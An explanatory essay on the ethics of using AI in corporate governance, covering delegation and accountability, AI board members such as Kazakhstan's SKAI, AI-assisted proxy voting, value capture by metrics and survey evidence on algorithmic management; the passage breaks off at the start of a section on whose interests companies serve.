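# The ethics of using AI in corporate governance

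## What does it mean to use AI to govern a company?

Corporate governance is the system by which a company sets its aims, makes its biggest decisions and oversees the people who run it. Directors and executives have begun to use artificial intelligence in this work. Some use it to summarise board papers, others ask a chatbot whether a strategy is sound, and a few boards have included an AI system in their meetings. The ethical questions are how much of a company's judgement people may hand to a machine and who is accountable for the result. Both depend on how companies divide power among people.

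### Shareholders, directors and executives

A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name, but human beings have to decide what it does. Shareholders supply capital in exchange for part of the profits, and they risk only the money they invested. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015, revised in 2023), a non-binding international standard, gives practical reasons why shareholders do not run the business. They differ in their interests, time horizons and abilities, and a business often needs quick decisions, so a company "cannot be managed by shareholder referendum". A small shareholder also has little reason to monitor the managers, since every other shareholder would benefit without contributing.

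Company law separates ownership from control. Shareholders elect and remove directors, approve changes to the company's constitution and vote on extraordinary transactions such as a sale of the whole business. In many countries they also vote on executive pay. The board of directors holds most other powers, including the power to appoint the chief executive. Some countries have a single board on which executives sit beside outside ("non-executive") directors. In others, a supervisory board, which often includes employee representatives, oversees a separate management board.

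Under the OECD principles, a board guides strategy, sets performance objectives, chooses the chief executive and replaces them if necessary, and ensures that executives' pay fits the company's longer-term interests. It also decides how much risk the company will accept and oversees major spending and acquisitions. Boards normally delegate daily management to executives and detailed work on audit, pay and nominations to committees of their own members. Much of the work left to the full board consists of governance judgements, which are decisions about a company's aims, leaders, risks or treatment of people that require someone to weigh reasons rather than only calculate. For example, a calculation can show whether a factory made a profit last year, but deciding whether to close a profitable factory that a town depends on requires a governance judgement.

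The separation creates a risk that people who control other people's money will use it for themselves. The law addresses this risk mainly through fiduciary duty, the duty of a person entrusted with another's interests to act with loyalty and care. For a director, care means acting in good faith, diligently and with full information. Loyalty means acting for the company and all its shareholders, even if one large shareholder put the director on the board.

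People have long disagreed about how far directors should also serve those who own no shares. Under the OECD principles, boards should act in the best interests of the company and its shareholders while taking account of workers, creditors, customers, suppliers and affected communities. Ahern (2026), writing on AI and the replacement of employees, compares four models of corporate purpose. They include shareholder primacy, which puts shareholders' returns first, and "enlightened shareholder value", which keeps that aim but has directors consider other groups while pursuing it.

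### Governance of AI and governance with AI

The legal scholar Andrew Godwin distinguishes governance of AI, which is a company's control of the AI it uses, from governance with AI, which is the use of AI by directors, executives or shareholders to govern the company. Michael Hilb had already used the same phrases in 2020. In *Corporate Responsibility and Directors' Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, takes up the distinction and concentrates on directors' own use of AI.

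A bank might use a machine-learning model to score loan applications. When its directors ask whether the model treats applicants fairly, and who in the bank checks it, this is governance of AI. When a director pastes the risk department's report on that model into a chatbot and asks which passages should worry the board, this is governance with AI. The two overlap, since a board that relies on AI has to control that AI too, and Bell wants large listed companies to give guidance on both. But a company could control its loan model perfectly and still have directors who let a chatbot do their thinking. This is the ethical problem of governance with AI, because directors are supposed to exercise judgement over everything else in the company, including its machines.

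### A ladder of roles

"Using AI to govern" covers arrangements that have little in common, but they can be ranked by how much of a decision the software's output determines.

1. AI summarises. Until recently, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *Bot on board* (2026), AI in board governance largely meant tools for managing papers, condensing documents and helping with minutes. The tool that Lloyds Banking Group announced for its boardroom in April 2026 belongs mostly here, since executives use it chiefly to prepare for meetings. Its possible uses also include assessing executives' performance, which would move it up the ladder.
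2. AI advises. In May 2024 the Real Estate Institute of New South Wales named a ChatGPT-based bot, "Alice Ing", as an adviser to its board. The institute's press release credited the bot with an IQ of 155 and promised that it would point out conflicts with the institute's mission and code of ethics.
3. AI proposes and a person approves. The chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean video game publisher, turned to ChatGPT for a way out of a payment his company had promised, and carried out almost all of its recommendations.
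4. AI decides within limits. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, gave an algorithm named Vital a place on its board in 2014. Vital had no vote. Yet the firm's managing director said the board had agreed to make no positive investment decision without Vital's corroboration, so the algorithm could stop an investment though it could not make one.
5. AI decides alone. For this there is a forecast and no real example. The legal scholar Martin Petrin expects "fused boards", in which one program takes over the work of all the directors, and eventually a single AI unit that manages the whole company. Even SKAI, the system that votes on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, has one vote among several human ones.

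Among other scales, Hilb's, which Godwin adopted, grades the kind of intelligence involved, from assisted through augmented, amplified and autonomous to "autopoietic" (self-producing). A ladder of roles instead grades the arrangement between the machine and the people, which can change while the software stays the same. For example, the same chatbot can summarise a contract and later propose a dismissal.

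A company can also use AI to different degrees for different decisions. In the China Business Law Journal's *AI and directors' duties*, Godwin sorts board decisions by subject (human resources, finance, strategy and governance) and by how certain and complex they are. He expects different forms of AI to suit different types of decision. He also thought AI could not yet replace human judgement on a board, though he was writing before his longer study of the subject came out in 2023. That is partly a claim about AI's capabilities, and that part may date quickly.

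### One acquisition on five rungs

Suppose a manufacturer is considering buying a smaller rival for $400 million. Management sends the directors 300 pages, including a valuation, the rival's main contracts and a report on its pension scheme.

If software summarises the documents, the directors still debate the purchase themselves, but they read only five pages. Those pages may leave out a pension deficit on page 212 of the original. Deciding what is important enough to discuss is part of the judgement, so the directors have handed some of that judgement to the software before the meeting starts.

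If software only advises, a director can ask it whether $400 million is too much for a deal and get an opinion with reasons. The board then has one more opinion to weigh, which may be valuable when management is too attached to the deal. Its influence depends on how willing the directors are to disagree with it.

A system that proposes would send the board a finished recommendation to buy the rival for up to $380 million and close its second plant. The directors would still vote, but now only those who object have to find reasons. The board will probably not discuss options the system never generated, such as a joint venture.

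Under an arrangement with limits, the board might authorise a system to complete any purchase below $20 million in the same industry, provided the company's debt ratio stays below a fixed level. The directors would still decide on the $400 million deal, but they would approve the smaller purchases only as a class, in advance, and nobody would judge each one individually. That may be sensible for the twentieth routine deal of the year, but much less so for a deal with an odd feature that the directors did not anticipate when they set the limits.

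An AI system that governed a company alone would decide whether the company should grow by buying rivals, and if so, which to buy, when and at what price. People would still choose its objective function, the quantity the system maximises. If that quantity is the share price over five years, workers at a plant would matter only to the extent that closing it affects the share price, even if nobody at the company had decided that they should matter so little.

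However, an AI's formal role can be a misleading guide to its influence. Vital was formally only an observer, but every investment required its approval. Krafton's chief executive kept full control of the decision, but then did nearly everything the chatbot recommended. Montagnani and Passador (2026) ask instead whether an algorithmic tool mediates human judgement or substitutes for it. Under the business judgement rule, judges do not second-guess an informed, good-faith business decision. Montagnani and Passador argue that courts should continue to defer to directors in this way only where the tool mediates their judgement. The minutes would record a vote in either case, but by this test a board that approves the $380 million bid after a serious argument has used a tool, while one that approves it unread has let the tool decide.

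### Delegation and reliance

Law and ethics both distinguish delegation, which means giving another party the power to decide, from reliance, which means making the decision oneself based on another party's information or advice. A company that uses an AI system to summarise, advise or propose is, at least on paper, relying on it, but a company that lets the system decide, even within limits, has delegated power to it.

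Boards routinely delegate decisions to people and rely on people's advice, and Australia's Corporations Act has rules for each. Directors may delegate any of their powers to a committee, a fellow director, an employee or "any other person". They are responsible for what the delegate does as if they had done it themselves, unless they had good grounds to think the delegate reliable, competent and likely to respect a director's duties. When directors rely on information or advice from an employee, a professional adviser or certain others, the Act presumes the reliance reasonable if they acted in good faith and made their own independent assessment.

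Software fits neither provision well. Bell concludes that directors have no power to delegate to an AI system, because it is not a person under the Act, and that a director who relies directly on its output cannot count on the presumption. He leaves open whether a board has in substance delegated to AI if it delegates a task to a manager who simply has AI do it, even though the paperwork would show a human delegate. Kourabas and Tsang (2025), in *The Board Monitoring Function*, distinguish systems that augment decisions from systems that automate them, and conclude from Australian law that individual directors remain responsible for the board's ultimate decisions even where AI has helped to make them.

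### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday speech, "responsible", the word used in that conclusion, can mean at least three things. Responsibility, in the sense that concerns moral philosophers, means that someone can properly be blamed, praised or asked for reasons for what was done. Accountability means having to explain a decision to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal obligation to pay or be punished, and it can exist without blame. In the simplest case one person carries all three, but in companies they often do not all fall on the same person. Krafton's dispute, as Bell recounts it, is a good example.

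When Krafton bought the games studio Unknown Worlds, it agreed to pay a further $250 million, known as an earnout, if the studio did well enough after the sale. Internal projections indicated that the studio's next game would easily trigger the payment. Krafton's chief executive decided that he had made a bad deal and asked the company's lawyers how to get out of it. They warned him that dismissing key employees for cause would not end the obligation and would expose Krafton to a lawsuit. He turned to ChatGPT instead. A Delaware court found that Krafton then dismissed the key employees without valid cause and improperly seized operational control of the studio. The chief executive later deleted the chat logs.

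Krafton's chief executive is the most natural person to blame, because he had sound advice, understood it, and went looking for different advice. Krafton was liable as the party to the contract, and the court reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the earnout period. Krafton's shareholders therefore bear some of the cost of a plan that none of them chose as shareholders. Krafton's chief executive is accountable to its board, which can demand an explanation and dismiss him. The court did not consider whether he had breached his duties to Krafton, because nobody had brought that claim. The deleted logs do not change who deserved blame, but anyone who wants an explanation of his decision needs a record of how he reached it.

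ChatGPT was only a cause in this case. It could not pay damages or lose a job, and few people would think it deserved the blame. There was still an obvious person to hold accountable, because a chief executive stood between ChatGPT and the outcome. That person becomes harder to identify as AI takes on more of the work of governing.

Lawyers have begun to put the problem in similar terms. The International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* raises the questions of whether AI can exercise fiduciary judgement and who is responsible when AI-assisted decisions cause harm. The question of purpose comes before both, because a system can pursue only the aims that someone has given it, and people disagree about what a company is for. Any use of AI in governing a company, from a five-page summary to a fused board, therefore raises three questions: whose ends it serves, who judges, and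 who answers for the decision afterwards.

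## How far have companies gone?

Several companies have announced an AI director or chief executive. The software usually had less power than its title suggested, and the announcements attracted far more attention than anything the software did afterwards. Directors have also quietly begun to use AI to prepare for meetings, and at least one large investor uses it to help decide how to vote its shares.

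### Early appointments

In 2014, the investment firm Deep Knowledge Ventures gave an AI system called Vital a seat on its board but no vote. News outlets reported that it was the world's first AI company director. Vital had the narrow job of comparing life-science companies the firm might invest in, using data such as clinical trials, patents and earlier rounds of funding. It could block an investment only because the board had made a rule allowing it. The board could have made the same rule about a spreadsheet, so the seat itself gave Vital no extra power, though it did bring publicity.

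In August 2022, NetDragon, a Chinese company that makes online games and educational software, named Tang Yu, an AI-powered "virtual humanoid robot", as rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. According to NetDragon, Tang Yu would speed up workflows and supply data and analysis for daily decisions. Plenty of business software does the same. A human chief executive also has to answer to the board when something goes wrong, and it is hard to see how Tang Yu could.

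International Holding Company, an investment group in Abu Dhabi, gave Aiden Insight, a system from the technology company G42, the more accurate title of "AI Observer". Aiden has no vote, but according to Ospanov (2025) in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, it follows the board's live discussions, picks out the main themes and offers analysis and recommendations.

### SKAI and its vote

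The best-documented case of an AI system with a board vote comes from Kazakhstan. Samruk-Kazyna, the country's sovereign wealth fund, holds stakes in the national railway, oil, uranium and telecoms companies, among others. The government is its only shareholder and the prime minister chairs its board. On 26 September 2025 the government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to that board.

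The fund presented SKAI to Kazakhstan's president at a technology forum a week later. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced the system as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors", and the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, called the appointment "a quantum leap". The announcement did not mention that SKAI would join its first meeting under a testing regime, which Khodjayev's *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights* (2025) reported the next day.

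SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs in a closed system on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. The fund gave it internal rules, outside regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. Officials have said that the fund uploaded these documents and trained SKAI on them, which could mean that developers adjusted the model itself or only that it can search the files. Either way, much of the material records earlier boards' decisions. These records should help SKAI detect when a proposal departs from past practice, but they are less useful for identifying mistakes in that practice.

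It is also unclear in what sense SKAI was independent. According to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), a Kazakh news report, the government's AI ministry owns the underlying language model. The government is also the shareholder that elected SKAI, and a company in the fund's portfolio runs the hardware. A human candidate with such ties would have trouble qualifying as an independent director. The fund seems to have since dropped the claim that SKAI is independent. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its reporting for 2025, lists four independent directors, all human, and lists SKAI simply as a member.

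*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) is the government's own account of SKAI's first meeting, in October 2025. SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge. The same passage lists 7,227 contracts with 497 producers, compared with 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. It is odd that the earlier year had fewer contracts than producers, and odder that the number of contracts then rose seventeenfold. This may be a misprint in the press release or a change in how the fund counts, and any mistake may not have been SKAI's, but a director should query figures like these. The account mentions questions from board members about how efficiently projects were being carried out, but none about the contracts.

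*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Zhakupov said SKAI "voted on all the items" at this meeting. In January 2026 the fund's head of digitalisation gave a fuller account at a government briefing. By then SKAI had taken part in six meetings, each with three to seven items, so it had cast between 18 and 42 votes. It wrote an opinion on each item and based its vote on that opinion. It voted in favour of practically every item, as did the other members.

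For most of that autumn the board had six human members, so SKAI could have broken a tie. But everyone voted the same way, so its vote probably changed nothing. The votes aren't evidence that SKAI judged well or badly, because boards often agree unanimously on well-prepared proposals, and a program that approved everything would have almost the same record. A better test would be to publish SKAI's opinions beside management's proposals, so outsiders could see whether it ever found a problem the directors had missed.

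Giving software a vote also raises the practical question of how it casts one. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* reports that the board met 21 times in 2025 and that 16 of those meetings were "absentee", meaning that members voted by ballot without gathering. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Kazakh firm Unicase, asks who would sign SKAI's ballot. People have to upload the papers, configure the system and sign on its behalf, and a court might regard this as delegation, which Kazakh law prohibits for directors. Whoever chooses the papers also has some influence over a vote that the board attributes to SKAI.

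### The legal dispute over SKAI

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies allows only a natural person (a human being) to be a director. When QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, challenged the appointment, the fund pointed to a separate law on the fund itself, under which its board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov is not persuaded, because that provision establishes who elects the directors but leaves open who is eligible. The general company law also still applies to the fund except where the law on the fund provides otherwise. If the fund's reading were right, the government could presumably also elect another company to the board, which Kazakhstan's company law does not allow.

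The financial regulator sided with the critics. *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (2026), from the Russian state news agency ТАСС, quotes the regulator's reply to QAMS. The regulator considers the rule mandatory for every joint-stock company, whether or not the state has a stake. It added that an independent director is supposed to have professional judgement and personal and fiduciary responsibility. QAMS also asked the Prosecutor General for a legal assessment.

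SKAI stayed on the board even though, in the regulator's opinion, its appointment conflicts with the law. One reason may be that few people can challenge its votes in court and none of them wants to. Ospanov explains that a board decision can be challenged by a shareholder, or by a director who voted against it or did not take part. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which elected SKAI. Investors who do business with the fund or hold its securities have the most to lose from an invalid decision, and Ospanov advises those entering into transactions to consider asking for written promises of compensation.

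By mid-2026, official descriptions of SKAI had become more modest. In a draft listing document filed in Hong Kong, the fund's railway subsidiary called it "an additional member on a pilot basis". The legal problem remains, because the regulator's objection applies to a temporary director as much as to a permanent one.

The pilot's future is uncertain. The fund got a new chief executive on 1 December 2026. Kemelova (2026) reported in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that on the same day the president criticised the fund's ineffective boards and gave the government one month to prepare a reform package. He also wants the fund's companies to lead in adopting advanced technology, so the reform could as easily expand SKAI's role as end it.

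Samruk-Kazyna's plans for AI below board level may matter more than SKAI's vote. The fund's *Artificial intelligence as a strategic tool* reports that more than 35 AI agents already work in areas such as hiring, procurement and investment, and sets a target of up to 70% of decisions taken "with AI support". That support could mean a summary or a recommendation that people routinely accept, and the ethical difference is large.

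### What directors ordinarily do with AI

Boards mostly use AI without giving it a seat. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Others may have done so earlier without acknowledging it. According to Birchall, who cites a report in *The Times*, executives and directors at Lloyds use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material and counter human bias.

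Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a fund-services firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy up minutes. Because her firm works with so many boards, her account is probably the best available description of ordinary practice. One director she has known for years has begun asking questions they would never have asked before. She has also heard of boards using AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job.

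Some directors and executives use AI to argue with. Some clients of Diligent, which sells board software, build digital replicas of their colleagues to rehearse difficult discussions. One chief executive has AI play an activist investor, and a director at a company that makes many acquisitions asks it to argue against every deal. Diligent's chief executive, Brian Stafford, thinks this helps because no director has to play devil's advocate and the board avoids awkward arguments.

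An objection from a chatbot is useful if nobody would otherwise object. But some of the value of dissent on a board comes from the awkwardness of opposing colleagues. A director who objects to an acquisition can keep objecting, ask for the objection to go into the minutes, and resign over it. Colleagues know this and have to respond. They can ignore a chatbot's objection without consequence, and they may feel that the deal has survived a challenge even though no director was prepared to press one.

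Stafford also tells of a chief executive who said he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with AI, and asked whether it would cost half what he paid them. "I want to make them nervous," he said. Stafford took this partly as a joke, and his account may be biased because he sells software. Still, directors are supposed to oversee the chief executive. If the chief executive chooses the system that advises the board, or threatens to replace directors with it, AI could weaken the board even if its advice is good.

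Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, says he knows of boards that have given a bot a seat and a vote, though he calls this "very uncommon". Birchall names only SKAI, so other boards may have done this without publicity. Even Pippa Begg, chief executive of Board Intelligence, which sells AI software to boards, thinks giving AI a formal vote would be "a dangerous leap".

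### What the surveys measure

Surveys give higher numbers than the public cases suggest, but their questions differ. Bell cites a 2025 survey by the accounting and consulting firm PwC in which 35% of 638 American directors said their boards had incorporated AI into their "oversight roles". A director might say yes because the board uses a chatbot (governance with AI) or because it now oversees the company's own AI (governance of AI), so the 35% is not a reliable measure of either.

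In March 2025 the Institute of Directors, a British membership body, found that 62.5% of the business leaders it surveyed used AI in their work, about half of them only "sometimes". Many uses of AI at work have nothing to do with a board, so the figure does not measure AI use in governance. A quarter of respondents named the lack of an internal AI policy, strategy or data framework among their biggest barriers or concerns.

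In December 2025, the Australian Institute of Company Directors published a report on directors' own use of AI. Bell draws on it to list uses ranging from investment and personnel selection to modelling scenarios for a company's strategy. The list shows what directors try, but not how often they do it.

Board Intelligence surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. According to Birchall, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions should stay with people as AI improves. The figure deserves some caution because Board Intelligence profits if boards think the question is urgent. Diligent's anecdotes deserve caution for the same reason. PwC also sells advice to large companies, but its figure is hard to use mainly because of the wording.

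A review of public reporting by Australia's 21 largest listed companies, done for Bell in April 2026, found no standard way of reporting on AI or its governance. Companies that mention AI often do so in general terms. Shareholders would usually have no way to find out whether directors had read the papers for a large acquisition or only an AI summary of them.

### AI and shareholders' votes

AI has also begun to influence how shareholders vote. Most shareholders skip the annual meeting and vote by proxy, instructing someone else to cast their vote. A large asset manager, which invests other people's savings, holds shares in thousands of companies and has to decide how to vote at each one on directors, executive pay and shareholder proposals. Many managers therefore buy recommendations from proxy advisers. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

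In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm stopped using proxy advisers for its votes in American companies. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*, a Bloomberg story that relies on an unnamed source, reports that an internal AI platform, Proxy IQ, manages the votes and analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings. The headline suggests that AI does the voting, but the internal memo quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* (2026) describes a tool that "aggregates and analyzes proprietary data" for portfolio managers, who use the results to guide their votes. How much JPMorgan has automated depends on how often those managers depart from the tool's suggestions, and that number is not public.

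The history of proxy advisers helps explain why this could spread. Brian Daly, who directs the investment-management division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, described that history in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), a speech he gave the day after the news about JPMorgan. In his account, regulators' insistence that votes must serve the client gradually became a habit of voting on everything. This was expensive, so managers bought recommendations, and a "small oligopoly" of advisers gained power over companies in which they owned no shares. An AI system makes it even cheaper to vote on everything without anyone thinking about each vote.

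Daly may overstate the advisers' power. According to The Daily Upside, ISS recommended voting for 61% of environmental proposals in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but average shareholder support fell much less, from 21% to 15%. The proposals differed from year to year, so the comparison is rough. Still, if most investors had followed ISS, support should have been much higher in 2024 and fallen much further in 2025.

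If many investors did rely on one source, its mistakes would matter more than the same number of mistakes spread among them. Suppose eleven investors hold equal stakes and each has a 20% chance of misjudging a pay plan. If their errors are independent, a majority gets it wrong only about 1.2% of the time, because the errors tend to cancel out. If all eleven instead follow one AI model that errs 10% of the time, each investor judges better, but they all err together, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time, more than eight times as often as before.

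Real investors are less independent than the example assumes, since they read the same news and company reports, so the true difference would be smaller. The example also assumes that every vote has a right answer, but investors often disagree because they want different things from a company, such as higher profits this year or lower emissions in ten years. A shared model could hide that disagreement by giving them all the same default. Companies would also have a reason to tailor their proposals to the model.

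However, JPMorgan's decision could make votes more varied. Rourke Reed (2026), in *JPMorgan's Split With Proxy Advisers*, expects more differences between investors if large managers replace the advisers' standard recommendations with their own methods. Bryan McGannon of US SIF, an association for sustainable investment, told The Daily Upside that AI could help new proxy advisers enter the market. The effect depends largely on how different the new systems are, because managers with different voting policies may still make the same mistake about a complicated merger if their systems all use the same language model to read the documents.

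The SEC has since eased the pressure on investment advisers to vote every share their clients hold. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) reported on 2 December 2026 that SEC guidance allows them to abstain, pass the choice to the fund's investors, or use "mirror voting", which means copying the result among other shareholders. The next day, the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, urged advisers to rely less on any single source of advice and reminded them that they remain responsible for their votes even when they use a proxy adviser (*SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes*, EconoTimes, 2026).

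Mirror voting could work against the first part of that advice. If investors holding 30% of a company's shares follow the same AI model, and index funds holding another 40% mirror how everyone else votes, then the other 60% of shares decide the outcome, and the model determines half of those votes.

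## What would it mean for the technology to serve people?

Almost everyone agrees that AI in business should serve people, probably because the phrase rules out so little. Leo XIV (2025) wrote *Message of Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Second Annual Conference* for a meeting in Rome on AI, ethics and corporate governance. In it, he repeated his predecessor's description of AI as "above all else a tool", which takes much of its ethical force from the intentions of the people using it. He wanted people to judge AI by whether it helps humans develop intellectually and spiritually as well as materially.

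That standard is demanding, but broad enough that a chief executive who uses AI to cut 400 jobs could claim to meet it because lower prices help thousands of customers. It is easier to say how technology can fail to serve people. A company may treat people only as inputs to the system's objective, or replace its own aims with what the system can measure. Or its people may adapt their judgement to suit the system. In each case people have begun to serve the tool, and someone who knows the company well could check whether this has happened.

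### People as inputs

Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), holds that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in anyone else, merely as a means, but always also as an end. Because of the word "merely", the formula permits employers to use employees to get work done, and employees to use employers to get paid. Kant objects to treating people as if only their usefulness mattered, so that their own purposes, and their ability to accept or reject reasons, count for nothing.

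A board can use a thought experiment to test whether a system serves people. Suppose a scheduling system recommends giving warehouse staff two weeks' notice of their shifts, because shorter notice makes more of them resign. Now suppose unemployment rises and the company can replace anyone within a day. If the system switches to two hours' notice and nobody at the company sees a reason to object, the company only ever considered the staff's interests because replacing staff was expensive. A company can pass this test and still sometimes override those interests, for example by calling staff in at short notice during a flood, as long as it gives their free time real weight.

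Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), worried instead about work that uses too little of a person's mind. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he called it degrading to chain a person to an oar as a source of power, and almost as degrading to give someone repetitive factory work that needs a tiny fraction of a human brain. A job doing the few things that software cannot yet do would fail Wiener's test, though not obviously Kant's, even if the worker agreed to it freely, earned good money and received a full explanation of every instruction.

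Catholic social teaching goes further than either. In the encyclical *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II wrote that work exists for the person and not the person for work. He also gave labour priority over capital, since machines are instruments that earlier labour produced. He thought technology was normally an ally of workers but could become almost an enemy if it took away their jobs, satisfaction or responsibility. On this view, even generous compensation for lost wages does not make up for everything a company's former employees lost. People who do not share the theology can accept that point, though they may doubt that labour should always have priority, for example when the capital belongs to a pension fund for retired nurses.

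### Measures in place of aims

The philosopher Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a couple who, on a European holiday with friends, kept missing the opera and cancelling dinners because they had not met their daily Fitbit step goals. He doubts that they ever decided steps mattered more than friendship; the step count was just clearer than anything else they cared about.

Value capture, as Nguyen defines it, begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings present them with an explicit and usually simplified version of those values, often a number. That version then comes to dominate their reasoning without being adapted to their own circumstances. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which Nguyen says the simplified version can come from technologies as well as institutions.

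Value capture can happen without a reward. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. The committee behind it warned loudly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but governments came to care a great deal about their rank, even though no concrete benefit depended on it. The case, which Nguyen takes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, suggests that a board could become attached to a score even if nobody's bonus depended on it.

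Nguyen also describes a subtler form, "application capture", which seems especially likely on boards. The group still describes its values in the old terms, but uses the metric to judge whether it has lived up to them. For example, directors may sincerely say they value customers' trust, but measure it by the number of complaints each quarter. If the company makes it harder to complain, the number falls and the directors believe trust has risen.

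Boards can still use metrics. Nguyen excludes cases where people use a simple measure as a stand-in, under the control of their fuller values. Someone who wants to be healthier can aim at a step count for a few months, ask whether they feel better, and drop it if they don't. Directors can usefully ask when they last changed or dropped a measure because it had stopped serving its purpose. If they never have, they may just have chosen good measures, but they have little evidence that they are still in control of them.

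In *Self-Driving Corporations?* (2020), the law professors Armour and Eidenmüller argued that AI could make this problem worse. Machine-learning analysis has to focus on measurable outcomes, and companies already tend to watch share prices, turnover and short-term risks too closely. Armour and Eidenmüller call this "dashboard myopia". Effects on outsiders, ethical questions and long-term risks are harder to measure and so easier to ignore.

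Their premise is now partly out of date. A language model can read 300 exit interviews and report that staff at one site feel humiliated, without anyone first turning humiliation into a number. This use of AI could correct dashboard myopia. But a board that wants to know whether the humiliation is easing will probably ask for a quarterly score, which would bring the myopia back.

### Judgement that adapts to the machine

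People can let a measure guide their decisions without believing in it. Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the effects of the *US News and World Report* rankings of American law schools. Before the rankings, schools pursued different missions, such as academic research or serving poor local communities, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Many administrators may have kept their old values, but schools that fell in the rankings quickly lost donations and applicants, so administrators worked towards the rankings too. Nguyen regards the applicants as captured and the administrators as responding to bad incentives.

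Managers whose proposals pass through an AI system are in a similar position to those administrators. A manager who believes in an apprenticeship scheme may leave it out of a proposal because the system scores such schemes badly. Finance staff may learn to write board papers so that the summarising tool picks the sentences they want directors to see. After a few years, the board receives hardly any proposals of the kinds that score badly, and directors could easily conclude that good ones are rare.

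A company could check how an AI system affects managers' proposals by having managers draft some of them before seeing the system's output, then comparing the drafts with what they submit afterwards. Some changes may be improvements, since the output may have helped managers drop poor ideas. It would be worrying if managers could give no reason for a change except the system's score.

Leo XIV warned against confusing access to data with intelligence and asked the conference to consider the apprenticeship between generations through which young people learn to make mature decisions. He was writing about young people generally, but many future directors learn to judge proposals in a similar way, by drafting them and having an experienced colleague critique them. If software writes both the draft and the critique, the company saves time now but may have fewer people in twenty years who can tell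 when the software is wrong.

### Evidence from algorithmic management

There is little direct evidence of any of this on boards, but there is more from lower down the company, where firms already use software to assign, monitor or rate work, a practice known as algorithmic management. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The survey covered 15 uses, including setting schedules, tracking the tone of phone calls and punishing poor performance. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

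These numbers are less dramatic than they sound, because the definition includes software that only collects data about workers, and many of the tools involve no AI. The number of tools per firm is more informative. According to the OECD, 76% of American managers said their firms provided ten or more of the 15 tools, while European firms most often provided three to five.

European firms also seem more cautious when the consequences for workers are more serious. On average, 69% used software to instruct workers and 67% to monitor them, but only 35% to evaluate them. The OECD suggests that regulation, the attitudes of firms and workers, and negotiation between them may all contribute. Among American firms, adoption was around 90% for all three purposes. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a response from the trade unions' advisory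 committee at the OECD, stresses that 55% of American firms monitor workers' conversations. TUAC campaigns for workers and naturally chose an alarming figure, but software that monitors conversations is more intrusive than software that sets shifts.

Managers' own answers give mixed evidence on whether they adapted their judgement to the software. About 60% said the tools had improved their decisions, which they attributed to having more information, deciding faster and having more autonomy. That counts against the idea that software simply turns managers into its assistants. But 27% of those who used the tools said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. A manager who acts on a recommendation without understanding its logic has adapted to the machine at least to some extent, even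 if the recommendation is good.

All these answers came from managers assessing tools that make their own jobs easier. People aren't always good judges of whether their decisions have improved, and the survey did not cover the workers affected by those decisions. FEPS, a centre-left European think tank, published a Finnish survey that did cover workers. It found that employers could avoid the harmful effects of algorithmic management, provided they told employees how they used it. But fewer than half the respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them or felt they could influence such decisions.

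*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) gives some reason for optimism. In a laboratory experiment, workers, managers and works council representatives discussed a new technology and agreed on a design they believed would preserve the productivity gains and improve the jobs. Nobody had yet tested the design in a working firm. Still, if a technology's effect on workers depends on its design, a board that adopts a worse version can't blame the technology for the result.

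### Which people?

A system that maximises returns to shareholders serves people, because shareholders are people, or institutions such as pension funds that invest on people's behalf. Whether this is enough depends on whose interests a company should serve.

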